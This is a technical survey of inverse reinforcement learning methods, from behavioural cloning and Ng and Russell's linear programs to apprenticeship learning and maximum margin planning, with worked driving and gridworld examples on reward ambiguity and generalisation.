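# Inverse reinforcement learning algorithms compared: what each recovers, how well it generalises and where it fails

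## What inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods are machine-learning methods that take examples of behaviour and infer a reward function that would account for them. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes this function and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Russell, presented the first methods for solving it in 2000.

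Inverse reinforcement learning is attractive in practice because good rewards are hard to write by hand. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, give the example of a car joining a busy motorway. A designer might award +1 for each action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic and −1 for each action that does the opposite. This reward leaves out the distance to the cars in front and behind, and the designer has to balance each added term against the rest by trial and error. Recordings of people merging already exist, and inverse reinforcement learning can try to infer a reward from them instead.

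### The decision process

Most of the algorithms model the behaviour as a Markov decision process (MDP), which describes someone acting step by step in an uncertain world. For the merging driver, the states are the positions and speeds of the cars nearby, and the actions are to brake, coast or accelerate. The dynamics $T(s' \mid s,a)$ give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. This probability depends on how the car responds to the pedal and how other drivers react. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to each state and action. A reward $t$ steps ahead is weighted by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is usually a little below 1, so later rewards count for less.

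A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probabilities of the actions. Its value is the discounted reward it can expect to collect from a starting state $s_0$:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0,\pi\right]$$

An optimal policy has the highest value attainable from every state. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions, and the demonstrator is whoever produced it (called the "expert" in many papers). Classical IRL starts with the demonstrations and the whole MDP except for the reward $R$, and assumes that the demonstrator's policy is optimal for the missing reward.

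### Copying the driver or inferring the reward

The most direct way to use recorded demonstrations is to copy them. Behavioural cloning fits a policy by ordinary supervised learning, with each recorded state as the input and the action taken there as the correct output. It infers no reward, and it needs neither knowledge of the environment's dynamics nor any interaction with the environment.

Its weakness is compounding error, in which small errors lead the policy into states that are unlikely in the demonstrations, where it makes further errors. If the cloned policy brakes slightly late, for example, the car ends up closer to the lorry ahead than any recorded driver came. The policy has little training data for that state, so it errs again. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the same sequence in robots.

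If the policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $H$ steps while it stays among familiar states, the probability that it errs at some point is at most $\varepsilon H$. One error can lose the reward from up to $H$ steps, so the expected loss is at most about $\varepsilon H^2$. With a 1% error rate, this bound is one step's worth of reward for a ten-step task, but a hundred steps' worth, or all of the task's reward, for a hundred-step task.

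How bad this gets depends on the setting. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) collects the main results for finite problems. With $n$ demonstrations the loss shrinks as $H^2/n$, and Rajaraman and colleagues showed in 2020 that this rate is tight when the states and actions form a finite table. For cloning that maximises the log-probability of the demonstrator's actions, Foster and colleagues (2024) obtained a rate of $H\log|\Pi|/n$ when the demonstrator is deterministic, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. This rate is only linear in the horizon $H$. The two results are compatible because $\log|\Pi|$ itself grows with $H$ if the policy may differ at every step. Continuous control, such as steering or moving a robot arm, is much harder. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*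 (2025), Simchowitz and colleagues proved that no change to the learning procedure can rule out exponentially growing errors in this setting.

One standard remedy, DAgger (short for data aggregation), runs the cloned policy, has the demonstrator label each state the policy reached with the right action, adds these examples to the training set and trains the policy again. This works only while the demonstrator is available to label new states.

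In the template that Arora and Doshi draw from the IRL literature, the algorithm guesses a reward, solves the MDP for the best policy under that guess, compares the resulting behaviour with the demonstrations, adjusts the guess and repeats. Solving the MDP takes most of the computing time, because each round contains a complete reinforcement learning problem. But the learner plans or practises with the dynamics, so its training can cover states that the demonstrator never entered. For example, if the reward is low close behind a lorry, the best policy from that position is to drop back, even if no demonstration shows a driver doing so.

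That argument makes a strong assumption, that the inferred reward is right in places where nobody drove. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Adams, Cody and Beling, 2022) summarises a 2013 experiment by Piot and colleagues that compared IRL with direct imitation. Estimating the reward led to a worse final policy than imitation when rewards were complicated and the dynamics unchanged, but to a clearly better one when rewards were simple or the dynamics were altered. Piot and colleagues later found that IRL could also outperform imitation with complicated rewards, given a good representation of the reward and the dynamics.

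### Why there is no unique answer

Even perfect recordings that showed the demonstrator's action in every state would not determine the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch make this point in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, then examine the conditions under which the ambiguity shrinks.

A large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal, a problem Ng and Russell call degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which gives every policy a value of zero and so makes every policy optimal, whether the driver is careful or reckless. The scale of the reward is also undetermined, because doubling every reward doubles the value of every policy without changing their ranking.

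Potential shaping is a subtler change. Pick any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, a "potential", to each state, and define a new reward

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here the reward may also depend on the next state $s'$. Along any trajectory, the $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ added at the first step cancels the $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the discounted second step, and so on. For a bounded potential and $\gamma<1$, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. Every policy's value from $s_0$ changes by that same amount, so the optimal policy stays optimal.

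Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition that extra reward does no harm if an agent cannot gain it by going round in circles. If the start of the slip road has potential 0 and the position beside a gap has potential 10, with $\gamma=0.9$, then drawing level with the gap adds $0.9\times10-0=9$ to the reward. Falling back one step later subtracts 10, which discounts to 9, so the round trip adds nothing.

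In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that positive scaling and potential shaping preserve the optimal policy. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the MDP, any other transformation may change it. This second result concerns transformations that preserve the optimal policy in every environment, and many more rewards fit the same behaviour within a particular one.

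The feasible reward set collects them all. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, define it as the set of rewards under which the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$ does as well as any policy could:

$$\mathcal{R}(\pi_E)=\{R : V^{\pi_E}(R)=V^{*}(R)\}$$

The values are measured from the task's starting state, and $V^{*}$ is the highest attainable value. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) uses a stricter version, in which the demonstrator cannot gain in any state by departing from its policy once and then returning to it.

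The members of the stricter set can be written out. Metelli and colleagues did so in 2021 for tasks without a fixed end, and *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does the same for tasks of fixed length. With discounting the formula is

$$R(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')-A(s,a)\,\mathbb{1}[\pi_E(a\mid s)=0]$$

Here $V$ can be any function of the state, and $A$ can be any non-negative penalty on the actions that the demonstrator never takes. The first two terms are potential shaping with $\Phi=-V$. Setting $V$ and $A$ to zero gives the zero reward, so being in the set is little reason to choose a reward.

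Normalising the reward reduces the ambiguity a little. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) allows only non-negative rewards that sum to one over all states and actions, which fixes the scale and excludes the zero reward. But a reward spread evenly over all states and actions still meets these conditions and, like the zero reward, makes every policy optimal.

### What an algorithm may return

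Because of this ambiguity, methods classed as IRL return different things. Some are designed to find a policy, and the reward is a by-product of the search. Abbeel and Ng (2004) acknowledge in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their algorithm may never recover the demonstrator's reward, but its policy performs nearly as well as the demonstrator's under that reward.

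Other methods return one reward and need a rule for choosing it from the feasible rewards. The choice also depends on how the algorithm models the demonstrator. Lazzati and colleagues note that some methods assume the demonstrator acts exactly optimally, while others assume it takes better actions with higher probability, and that the same policy leads to different rewards under these two assumptions. Two algorithms can therefore return different rewards without either being wrong.

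Bayesian methods start with a prior over rewards, update it on the demonstrations and return the resulting probability distribution. Its spread shows how uncertain the reward remains. An algorithm can also return the feasible set itself, which requires no assumptions beyond the evidence. This is practical mainly for small problems. Lazzati and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, no algorithm can learn the set efficiently when the state space is large. They propose instead to score each candidate reward by the gap $V^{*}(R)-V^{\pi_E}(R)$ between the best possible performance under that reward and the demonstrator's performance. The feasible rewards are those with a gap of zero.

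### Four tests of generalisation

"Generalises well" can mean at least four things in this literature, and an algorithm may pass one test and fail another.

| Test | What differs from the demonstrations | On the slip road |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen states, same task | The learner meets states that no recording contains | A lorry leaves a shorter gap than any on record |
| New starting points | The task begins somewhere else | The car starts from a standstill halfway along |
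| New goals | The true reward changes | The driver wants the next exit, not the fast lane |
| New dynamics | The same actions lead to different states | Ice lengthens the braking distance |

Arora and Doshi count handling unseen states and new starting points as generalisation, and suggest testing it by withholding some demonstrations. This test is easy to run but rather lenient, because the withheld demonstrations contain only states that the demonstrator reached, so they miss the states where a policy that has drifted off course does badly.

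If the true reward has changed, an accurate copy of the old one is wrong, and the learner needs some way to represent goals in general. *ConTraIRL* (2026) studies a restricted case in which the demonstrations include the target's goal and the target's dynamics, but never the two together. When only the dynamics change, the true reward stays the same. Papers differ in what they count as dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) includes the distribution of starting states, so a result it reports about new dynamics may also involve new starting states.

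### Measuring success

Comparing the learned reward with the true one number by number is a poor test, since a rescaled copy would look wrong while inducing the same behaviour. Two rewards can also agree almost everywhere and still produce very different policies. Counting the states in which the learned and true policies disagree has its own flaw, because one wrong action at the moment of merging matters more than fifty harmless ones. (Researchers have since devised distances between rewards that allow for scaling and shaping.)

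The usual answer is value loss, the true reward forgone by acting on the learned one. Write $R$ for the true reward, $\hat R$ for the learned reward, and $\hat\pi_T$ for the policy that is optimal for $\hat R$ under dynamics $T$. Then

$$\text{value loss}_T(\hat R)=V^{*}_{T}(R)-V^{\hat\pi_T}_{T}(R)$$

Both terms use the true reward. Arora and Doshi use "inverse learning error" for a similar measure, with the demonstrator's policy in place of the optimal one. Villin and colleagues use a version that also credits a policy for randomness, and take the worst case over a collection of environments. All of these require knowing $R$, so they can only be used in experiments where the researchers wrote the reward themselves. Value loss is also not very informative about recovered rewards that leave many policies tied. If the recovered reward is zero everywhere, the value loss depends entirely on which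 of the tied policies the software picks.

When the dynamics change from $T$ to $T'$, the learner can transfer either its policy or its reward. In policy transfer, it runs the old policy $\hat\pi_T$ unchanged. In reward transfer, it keeps $\hat R$ and trains a new policy $\hat\pi_{T'}$, which takes more computation and requires either a model of the new setting or time to practise in it. Reward transfer is the main argument for IRL over cloning. Russell argued early on that a reward carries over more readily than a policy, since even a slight change in the environment can make a policy useless. Adams and colleagues go further and describe the reward that IRL learns as independent of the environment's dynamics.

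That is true of the demonstrator's real reward in the usual set-up. It need not be true of the reward that an algorithm returns, and tests in the training environment won't show the difference. One example is a reward of 0 whenever the learner takes the demonstrator's action and −1 otherwise. This reward is feasible for any deterministic demonstrator (set $V=0$ and $A=1$ in the formula above). A policy trained on it in the original environment reproduces the demonstrator exactly, so its value loss is zero. But if the road is icy, the best policy under this reward still brakes where the demonstrator braked on dry tarmac, even after retraining, just as a policy learned by behavioural cloning would.

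Shaping can do similar damage less visibly. If the learned reward depends only on the state and action, a shaping term takes the form $\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, which averages over next states and so contains the training dynamics $T$. Suppose braking always led to a state with potential 100 in training. With $\gamma=0.9$, the learned reward adds 90 for braking, and the next step cancels it by subtracting 100, discounted to 90. If braking on ice leads instead to a state with potential 0, the reward still adds 90 but the next step subtracts nothing. Since $\Phi$ is arbitrary, the distortion can be arbitrarily large while the training score stays perfect. A reward that also depends on the next state avoids this particular problem, because its shaping terms cancel under any dynamics.

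The true reward, a shaped copy that leaves the best behaviour unchanged, and a reward that fails when the dynamics change, such as when a road freezes, can therefore all produce a perfect score in the training environment. Villin and colleagues describe this limit for demonstrators whose choices are partly random. Demonstrations in one environment leave some components of the reward undetermined, and the learned reward transfers only to dynamics under which those components matter little.

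## The first algorithms, 2000 to 2004

Russell (1998) stated the inverse reinforcement learning problem in a three-page conference paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Choi and Kim (2011) reproduce the statement in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*. The task is to find the reward function that an agent is optimising, given a record of its behaviour over time in varied circumstances, a record of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical world, including the agent's body. Cao and colleagues point out that Russell also observed that the problem has no unique answer.

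*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out three methods. Each uses linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum of unknown numbers subject to limits on other weighted sums of those numbers. Standard software solves such problems quickly. The first two methods assume that every transition probability is known, while the third needs only a way to simulate the environment.

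### A known policy in a small world

The first program applies when there are few enough states to list, and it requires the demonstrator's action in every state. The reward depends only on the state, so it is a vector $R$ with one number per state. Let $T_E$ be the matrix whose rows give the next-state probabilities when the demonstrator chooses the action, and let $T_a$ be the corresponding matrix for taking action $a$ in every state. The value of the demonstrator's policy is the present reward plus the expected value of the next state, discounted by $\gamma$, so $V=R+\gamma T_E V$. Solving for $V$ gives $V=(I-\gamma T_E)^{-1}R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

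The policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it pays. The present state's reward is the same whichever action the agent takes, so only the next states matter: on average, the demonstrator's action must lead to states worth at least as much as those any other action leads to. That is $T_E V \succeq T_a V$, with $\succeq$ applied entry by entry. Substituting for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition:

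$$(T_E-T_a)(I-\gamma T_E)^{-1}R\succeq 0\quad\text{for every action } a$$

Everything that multiplies $R$ is known, so these are linear constraints on the reward. Every feasible state-only reward, including the zero reward, satisfies them. If the inequality is strict wherever $a$ differs from the demonstrator's action, the demonstrator's policy is the only optimal one.

To choose among the feasible rewards, Ng and Russell maximise a margin. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and following the demonstrator's policy afterwards. The program looks for the reward under which the demonstrator's action beats the runner-up by the largest total amount, less a penalty on large rewards:

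$$\max_R\ \sum_s\Big[Q(s,\pi_E(s))-\max_{a\neq\pi_E(s)}Q(s,a)\Big]-L\sum_s|R(s)|$$

It does so subject to the optimality condition and to a bound $|R(s)|\le R_{\max}$. Without the bound, doubling the reward would double the margin, and there might be no maximum. The penalty, weighted by $L$, tends to produce rewards that are zero in most states. This suits a task with a single goal, such as the Ng and Russell example reproduced in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, where only one state has a reward.

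The margin is a heuristic that assumes the demonstrator's choices were as clear-cut as the constraints allow, though a driver may well have found coasting almost as good as braking. It can also fail when several policies are optimal. If two actions lead to the same next state, the gap to the second-best action is zero under every reward, so that state doesn't affect the margin. Choi and Kim had more success when they summed the gaps to all the other actions.

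### Two states and a penalty

Suppose a world has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move, which always work. The discount factor is 0.9. The demonstrator moves from A to B and then stays there.

Staying in B for ever is worth $R(B)/(1-0.9)=10R(B)$. Starting from A is worth $R(A)+0.9\times10R(B)=R(A)+9R(B)$. In A the demonstrator prefers ending up in B, and in B it prefers remaining there, so both states impose the same requirement:

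$$10R(B)\ge R(A)+9R(B)$$

This reduces to $R(B)\ge R(A)$, which is all the demonstrations reveal.

The margin is $0.9(R(B)-R(A))$ in each state, or $1.8(R(B)-R(A))$ in total. With rewards bounded by 1, the program therefore maximises

$$1.8\,(R(B)-R(A))-L\,(|R(A)|+|R(B)|)$$

Each unit by which $R(B)$ rises above zero, or $R(A)$ falls below it, adds 1.8 to the objective and incurs a penalty of $L$. For the same demonstrations, the program therefore returns $+1$ for B and $-1$ for A if $L$ is below 1.8, but zero for both if $L$ is above 1.8, and every policy is optimal when both rewards are zero.

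Fischer (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explains that a penalty weight $L$ above some cutoff makes the reward zero everywhere, while a weight just below it gives the simplest reward that is not zero everywhere. (He prints the margin without its discount factor, which would put the cutoff here at 2.) Choosing a weight just below the cutoff is a sensible rule, but it is not derived from the demonstrations.

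In a world of two states, the answer $+1$ and $-1$ gives the right best policy even if the dynamics change, because any true reward with $R(B)>R(A)$ is a stretched and shifted copy of it. This can fail with three states. Suppose there is also a state C, each action leads directly to a chosen state, and the demonstrator goes to B from everywhere. The program then gives A and C the same reward at every setting of $L$, since no demonstration distinguishes them. If B later becomes unreachable, a policy trained on the learned reward may settle in either A or C, even if the demonstrator would have strongly preferred A.

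### Large state spaces and sampled trajectories

The matrices in the first program have a row and a column for every state, so a grid of 128 by 128 cells needs 268 million entries in each. The second program describes the reward by a short list of features instead. A feature is a number computed from the state, such as the car's speed or the gap to the lorry ahead, and the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ of them:

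$$R(s)=\alpha_1\phi_1(s)+\dots+\alpha_d\phi_d(s)$$

Only the weights $\alpha_i$ are unknown, and Ng and Russell keep each between $-1$ and 1. If $V_i$ is the value of the demonstrator's policy when feature $i$ alone is the reward, then that policy's value under the full reward is $\alpha_1V_1+\dots+\alpha_dV_d$, so the problem stays linear.

Describing the reward with a chosen set of features creates two difficulties. There may be infinitely many states, each with its own constraint, so the linear program checks only a finite sample of them. The features may also be unable to express any reward except zero that makes the policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore allow the constraints to be violated at a penalty. The program adds up how much better the states reached by the demonstrator's action are than those reached by the alternative, and it counts any shortfall double, a factor they chose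 by trial.

Both programs need the demonstrator's whole policy, which recordings of people merging do not provide. The third method learns from sampled trajectories instead. It does without explicit transition probabilities, but it must be able to simulate other policies and to find the best policy for any given reward. It proceeds in a loop:

1. Estimate the demonstrator's value from the starting state by averaging the discounted features along its trajectories.
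2. Start a list of rival policies with one random policy, and estimate its value in the same way.
3. Solve a linear program for the weights that give the demonstrator the largest total lead over the policies on the list, with any deficit again counting double.
4. Compute the best policy for the resulting reward, add it to the list and return to step 3.

In Choi and Kim's version, the loop ends when the newest policy's value is within a small tolerance of the demonstrator's, or after a set number of rounds. The algorithm solves a complete reinforcement learning problem in each round, whereas the first two programs only evaluate a policy that is already known. Lecture slides from Brown University describe it as impractical but an important first step.

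### Apprenticeship learning

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng kept the loop but changed its aim to finding a policy that performs as well as the demonstrator's, whatever the true reward is. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum $R^*(s)=w^*\cdot\phi(s)$ of $k$ known features, each between 0 and 1, and that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The demonstrator may be trying to maximise this reward without succeeding.

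The central quantity is a policy's feature expectations, the expected discounted total of each feature:

$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\right]$$

A policy's value is then $w^*\cdot\mu(\pi)$, which depends on the policy only through these $k$ numbers. In the two-state world, let there be one feature for being in A and one for being in B, with every policy starting in A. The demonstrator spends one step in A and the rest in B, so $\mu_E=(1,9)$. A policy that never leaves A has $\mu=(10,0)$.

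The max-margin version of the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Pick any policy $\pi_0$ and compute its feature expectations $\mu_0$.
2. Find the weight vector $w$, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator's lead over the best policy so far is largest. Call this lead $t$.
3. Stop if $t$ is at most a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for the reward $w\cdot\phi$ and its feature expectations, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

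The limit on the length of $w$ makes step 2 a quadratic program, the same one that a support vector machine solves to find the widest gap between two groups of points. Here one group contains only $\mu_E$, and the other contains the feature expectations of the policies found so far.

The projection version needs no such solver. It starts a single point $\bar\mu$ at $\mu_0$ and uses $w=\mu_E-\bar\mu$ as the reward weights. After computing the best policy for that reward, it draws a line from $\bar\mu$ to the new policy's feature expectations and moves $\bar\mu$ to the point on the line closest to $\mu_E$. It stops when $\bar\mu$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $\mu_E$. If the two-state run begins with the policy that never leaves A, the first weights are $(1,9)-(10,0)=(-9,9)$. The best policy for that reward goes to B and stays, which matches the demonstrator exactly after one round.

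In general, no single policy on the list is guaranteed to match $\mu_E$, so Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to finish. A person can inspect the policies and choose one, because under any allowed reward at least one of them performs within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator or better. Alternatively, the learner can mix the policies by drawing one at random at the start of each run and following it to the end, with probabilities chosen so that the average feature expectations are within $\varepsilon$ of $\mu_E$.

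### Why matching features is enough, and what it leaves open

Suppose the final policy or mixture $\tilde\pi$ has feature expectations within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's. For any weight vector $w$ that satisfies the assumptions,

$$|w\cdot\mu(\tilde\pi)-w\cdot\mu_E|\le\|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that a dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths. The second holds because $w$ has length at most 1. The resulting bound holds for every such $w$, so the learner does not have to find the true one. If the true reward differs slightly from a weighted sum of the features, the extra loss grows in proportion to the largest difference.

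This argument doesn't depend on the learned reward, which can be badly wrong. Suppose the two-state demonstrator starts in A and moves at every step, which gives $\mu_E=(5.26,\,4.74)$. If the algorithm again begins with the policy that never leaves A, its first reward favours B, and the best policy for that reward goes to B and stays there. A mixture that uses the first policy on 47% of runs and the second on 53% matches the demonstrator's feature expectations exactly, so the algorithm stops.

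Suppose the true reward is 1 in A and 0 in B. The demonstrator collects 5.26 on average. The mixture matches this average, as promised, although no single run of it resembles the demonstrator's behaviour. A new policy trained on the learned reward collects only 1, so the learned reward is useless beyond this imitation.

The guarantee also holds only under the conditions of the demonstrations. Feature expectations depend on the dynamics and on where runs begin, so a policy that matches the demonstrator's on a dry road may not match them on an icy one. Even under the same conditions, the guarantee covers only the average over starting points, and the learner may do worse than the demonstrator from some of them.

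Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions stop after at most

$$n=O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)$$

rounds. Under the current weights, each new policy scores at least as well as the demonstrator. Its feature expectations therefore lie level with $\mu_E$ or beyond it in the direction of $w$, and the line towards them passes closer to $\mu_E$ than the current point does. While the distance is still above $\varepsilon$, each round multiplies it by at most $\sqrt{k/(k+(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)}$.

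The second bound concerns demonstrations. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$m\ge\frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

trajectories. Neither bound contains the number of states or the complexity of the demonstrator's policy, an advantage that Arora and Doshi single out. The figures themselves are very cautious. With 64 features, a discount factor of 0.99, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible value and 95% confidence, the formula asks for about 100,000 demonstrations.

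### The gridworld and the motorway

The experiments needed far fewer. Abbeel and Ng's gridworld had 128 by 128 cells, four directions of movement and a 30% chance that an action would produce a random move instead. They divided the grid into 64 square regions, with one feature for each, and gave each region a 10% chance of having a positive reward. The demonstrator followed the optimal policy. The two versions converged at similar speeds over 30 rounds, with projection slightly ahead.

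They then varied the number of demonstrations and compared apprenticeship learning with three simple imitation methods. The first repeated the demonstrator's action in cells the demonstrator had visited and moved at random elsewhere. The other two used a single rule for each region. One always took the demonstrator's most frequent action there, and the other chose actions at random in proportion to how often the demonstrator took them there. Apprenticeship learning approached the demonstrator's performance after a few trajectories, and needed fewer when given the regions that carried rewards. The two region-based methods never reached that performance, because one rule per region cannot represent the optimal policy.

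This result is good evidence that a compact reward can guide behaviour in states the demonstrator never visited, but the comparison with behavioural cloning favoured apprenticeship learning. Apprenticeship learning received the full dynamics, which none of the three imitators used, and the first imitator did not generalise between neighbouring cells at all. Abbeel and Ng also scored their algorithm by the best policy it produced, which can't be identified without the true reward. The dynamics were the same in demonstration and test, so the experiment did not test generalisation to new dynamics.

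The second experiment used a driving simulator. The car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and could steer into any of three lanes or off the road on either side. Five features recorded its lane or roadside position and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in the same lane. One of the researchers demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and the researchers chose a policy by inspection.

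The lane and roadside figures for each style add up to one, so they can be read as shares of driving time. Each pair below lists the demonstrator's figure first and the learned policy's second.

| Style | Time in collision | Time in the style's main position | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0000 / 0.0001 | Right lane: 0.598 / 0.604 | −0.077 |
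| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 / 0.133 | Right lane: 0.470 / 0.576 | +0.234 |
| Right lane nice: leave the road to avoid cars | 0.000 / 0.000 | Right lane: 0.706 / 0.745 | −0.106 |
| Right lane nasty: drive off-road, return to hit cars | 0.060 / 0.057 | Off-road right: 0.706 / 0.733 | +0.108 |
| Middle lane: ignore all other cars | 0.060 / 0.054 | Middle lane: 1.000 / 1.000 | +0.009 |

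Abbeel and Ng judged the learned policies by eye and report that they reproduced every style. No true reward existed, so they could not measure value loss. Most of the learned weights make intuitive sense, but those for the last style include a preference that the demonstrations don't support. The demonstrator stayed in the middle lane, and the style involves no preference between the other two, yet the learned weights are −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right. The difference does not matter while the middle lane is open, but if roadworks closed it, a policy trained on this reward would favour the left lane over the right.

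### Where the early methods fail

All these methods depend on a correct model of the dynamics, or on a simulator that behaves like the real environment. Arora and Doshi point out that the model must include any noise in the demonstrator's controls. Errors in the model cause errors in the recovered reward. If the model overstates how sharply the car could brake, a driver who had to brake early will appear to value a long gap.

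The designer chooses the features, and the method cannot detect behaviour that none of them records. Abbeel and Ng list "not changing lanes too often" among the things that drivers care about, yet none of their simulator's 15 features registers a lane change. A policy could weave between lanes and still match all 15 features and satisfy the guarantee. Arora and Doshi also cite a proof by Neu and colleagues that the accuracy of IRL depends closely on how the features are scaled. A separate feature for every state and action could represent any reward, but $k$ would then grow with the size of the world, and both bounds grow with $k$.

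Solving the forward problem in every round also limits the size of world these methods can handle. The driving simulator experiment ran for 30 rounds, so it required solving 30 reinforcement learning problems, even on a simplified, discretised road. The work per round grows with the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe a state. Dividing the position and speed of each of three cars into ten levels produces a million states.

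A mixture of policies can also be awkward to use. It may drive one whole trip in the left lane and the next in the right to match a demonstrator who used both on every trip. *Apprenticeship learning using linear programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) removed both this problem and the repeated solving by recasting apprenticeship learning as one linear program. This produces a single stationary policy, meaning one fixed rule for each state, and in the paper's experiments it ran up to a hundred times faster than earlier methods. Many policies can still match the same feature expectations, and matching alone gives no reason to prefer one. Maximum entropy methods addressed this gap from 2008.

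## Margins, games and probabilities over rewards, 2006 to 2008

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm accepts any policy whose feature expectations match the demonstrator's, and the reward it ends with depends on how the search proceeds. In 2006 and 2007 researchers published four other ways to handle this ambiguity. One looks for a reward under which the demonstration scores higher than the alternatives by a margin. Another looks for a policy that does well under the worst possible reward. A third adjusts the reward until the best policy under it copies the demonstrator's actions, and the fourth assigns a probability to every possible reward.

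### A margin that grows with the mistake

Maximum margin planning came out of mobile robotics. An outdoor robot typically turns its sensor data into a map of features, such as slope and vegetation, and a planner then finds the lowest-cost path across a cost map. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, learn these costs from example paths instead of setting them by hand.

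A cost is a negative reward, and the reward is again a weighted sum of features. Let $f_i(y)$ be the feature totals along path $y$ on map $i$, and let $y_i$ be the demonstrated path. The loss $L_i(y)$ counts the cells on $y$ that the demonstrator did not visit. The weights $w$ should satisfy

$$w\cdot f_i(y_i)\ \ge\ w\cdot f_i(y)+L_i(y)\quad\text{for every path } y$$

Suppose the demonstrator drives over ten road cells instead of taking a shortcut across six grass cells. If each road cell costs 1, the demonstrated path costs 10, and the shortcut costs at least as much if grass costs at least 10/6, or 1.67, per cell. The shortcut has a loss of 6, so the margin requires it to cost at least 6 more than the demonstrated path, which raises the minimum for grass to 16/6, or 2.67, per cell. A path that differed from the demonstration in only one cell would need to cost only 1 more.

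Often no weights satisfy every constraint, so the method penalises shortfalls. In its simplest form it minimises

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_y\big(w\cdot f_i(y)+L_i(y)\big)-w\cdot f_i(y_i)\Big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. Zero weights no longer count as a perfect answer, because every alternative path then violates its margin. The algorithm repeats three steps:

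1. On each map, plan the best path under the current reward plus a bonus of 1 for every cell off the demonstrated path.
2. Subtract the demonstrated path's feature totals from the planned path's.
3. Move the weights a small step against the average difference, and shrink them slightly.

If the planned path crosses more grass than the demonstration, the algorithm raises the penalty for crossing grass. The objective is convex, so the search can't get stuck in an inferior local minimum. Any fast planner can produce the path, and Ratliff and colleagues used A*, a standard route-finding algorithm.

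Their first experiment used a satellite image. The planner kept to roads in a region outside the training data after training on a single path that followed a road, and kept to woodland after training on a path through trees. The second experiment used laser measurements from a helicopter, and the learned routes often matched the demonstrator's in held-out regions. A classifier that predicted the next move was right 70–85% of the time but produced poor routes. Costs fitted to hand-labelled terrain also did worse, even though the labeller had already seen the cost maps from maximum margin planning.

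These tests involved new maps, starting points and destinations, so they are early evidence for reward transfer. But the transfer depends on which features the training maps contain. If none contains water, the weight on water stays at its initial value of zero, and the planner adds no penalty for crossing it. Ratliff and colleagues suggest adding prior beliefs or constraints on the weights, which could prevent this.

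A suboptimal demonstrator causes a different problem. If the demonstrator takes a pointless detour along a road, no positive cost gives the longer path a lower total cost than the shorter one. The penalty still lowers the cost assigned to road, which distorts later choices between road and grass.

Scarce data can also lead to poor results. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Choi and Kim tested several methods in gridworlds with ten 50-step trajectories. With 36 features on a 24-by-24 grid, maximum margin planning found weights close to the true ones, yet its value loss was 10.74. Policy matching, the gradient method described below, had a value loss of only 0.15, though its weights were much further from the true ones.

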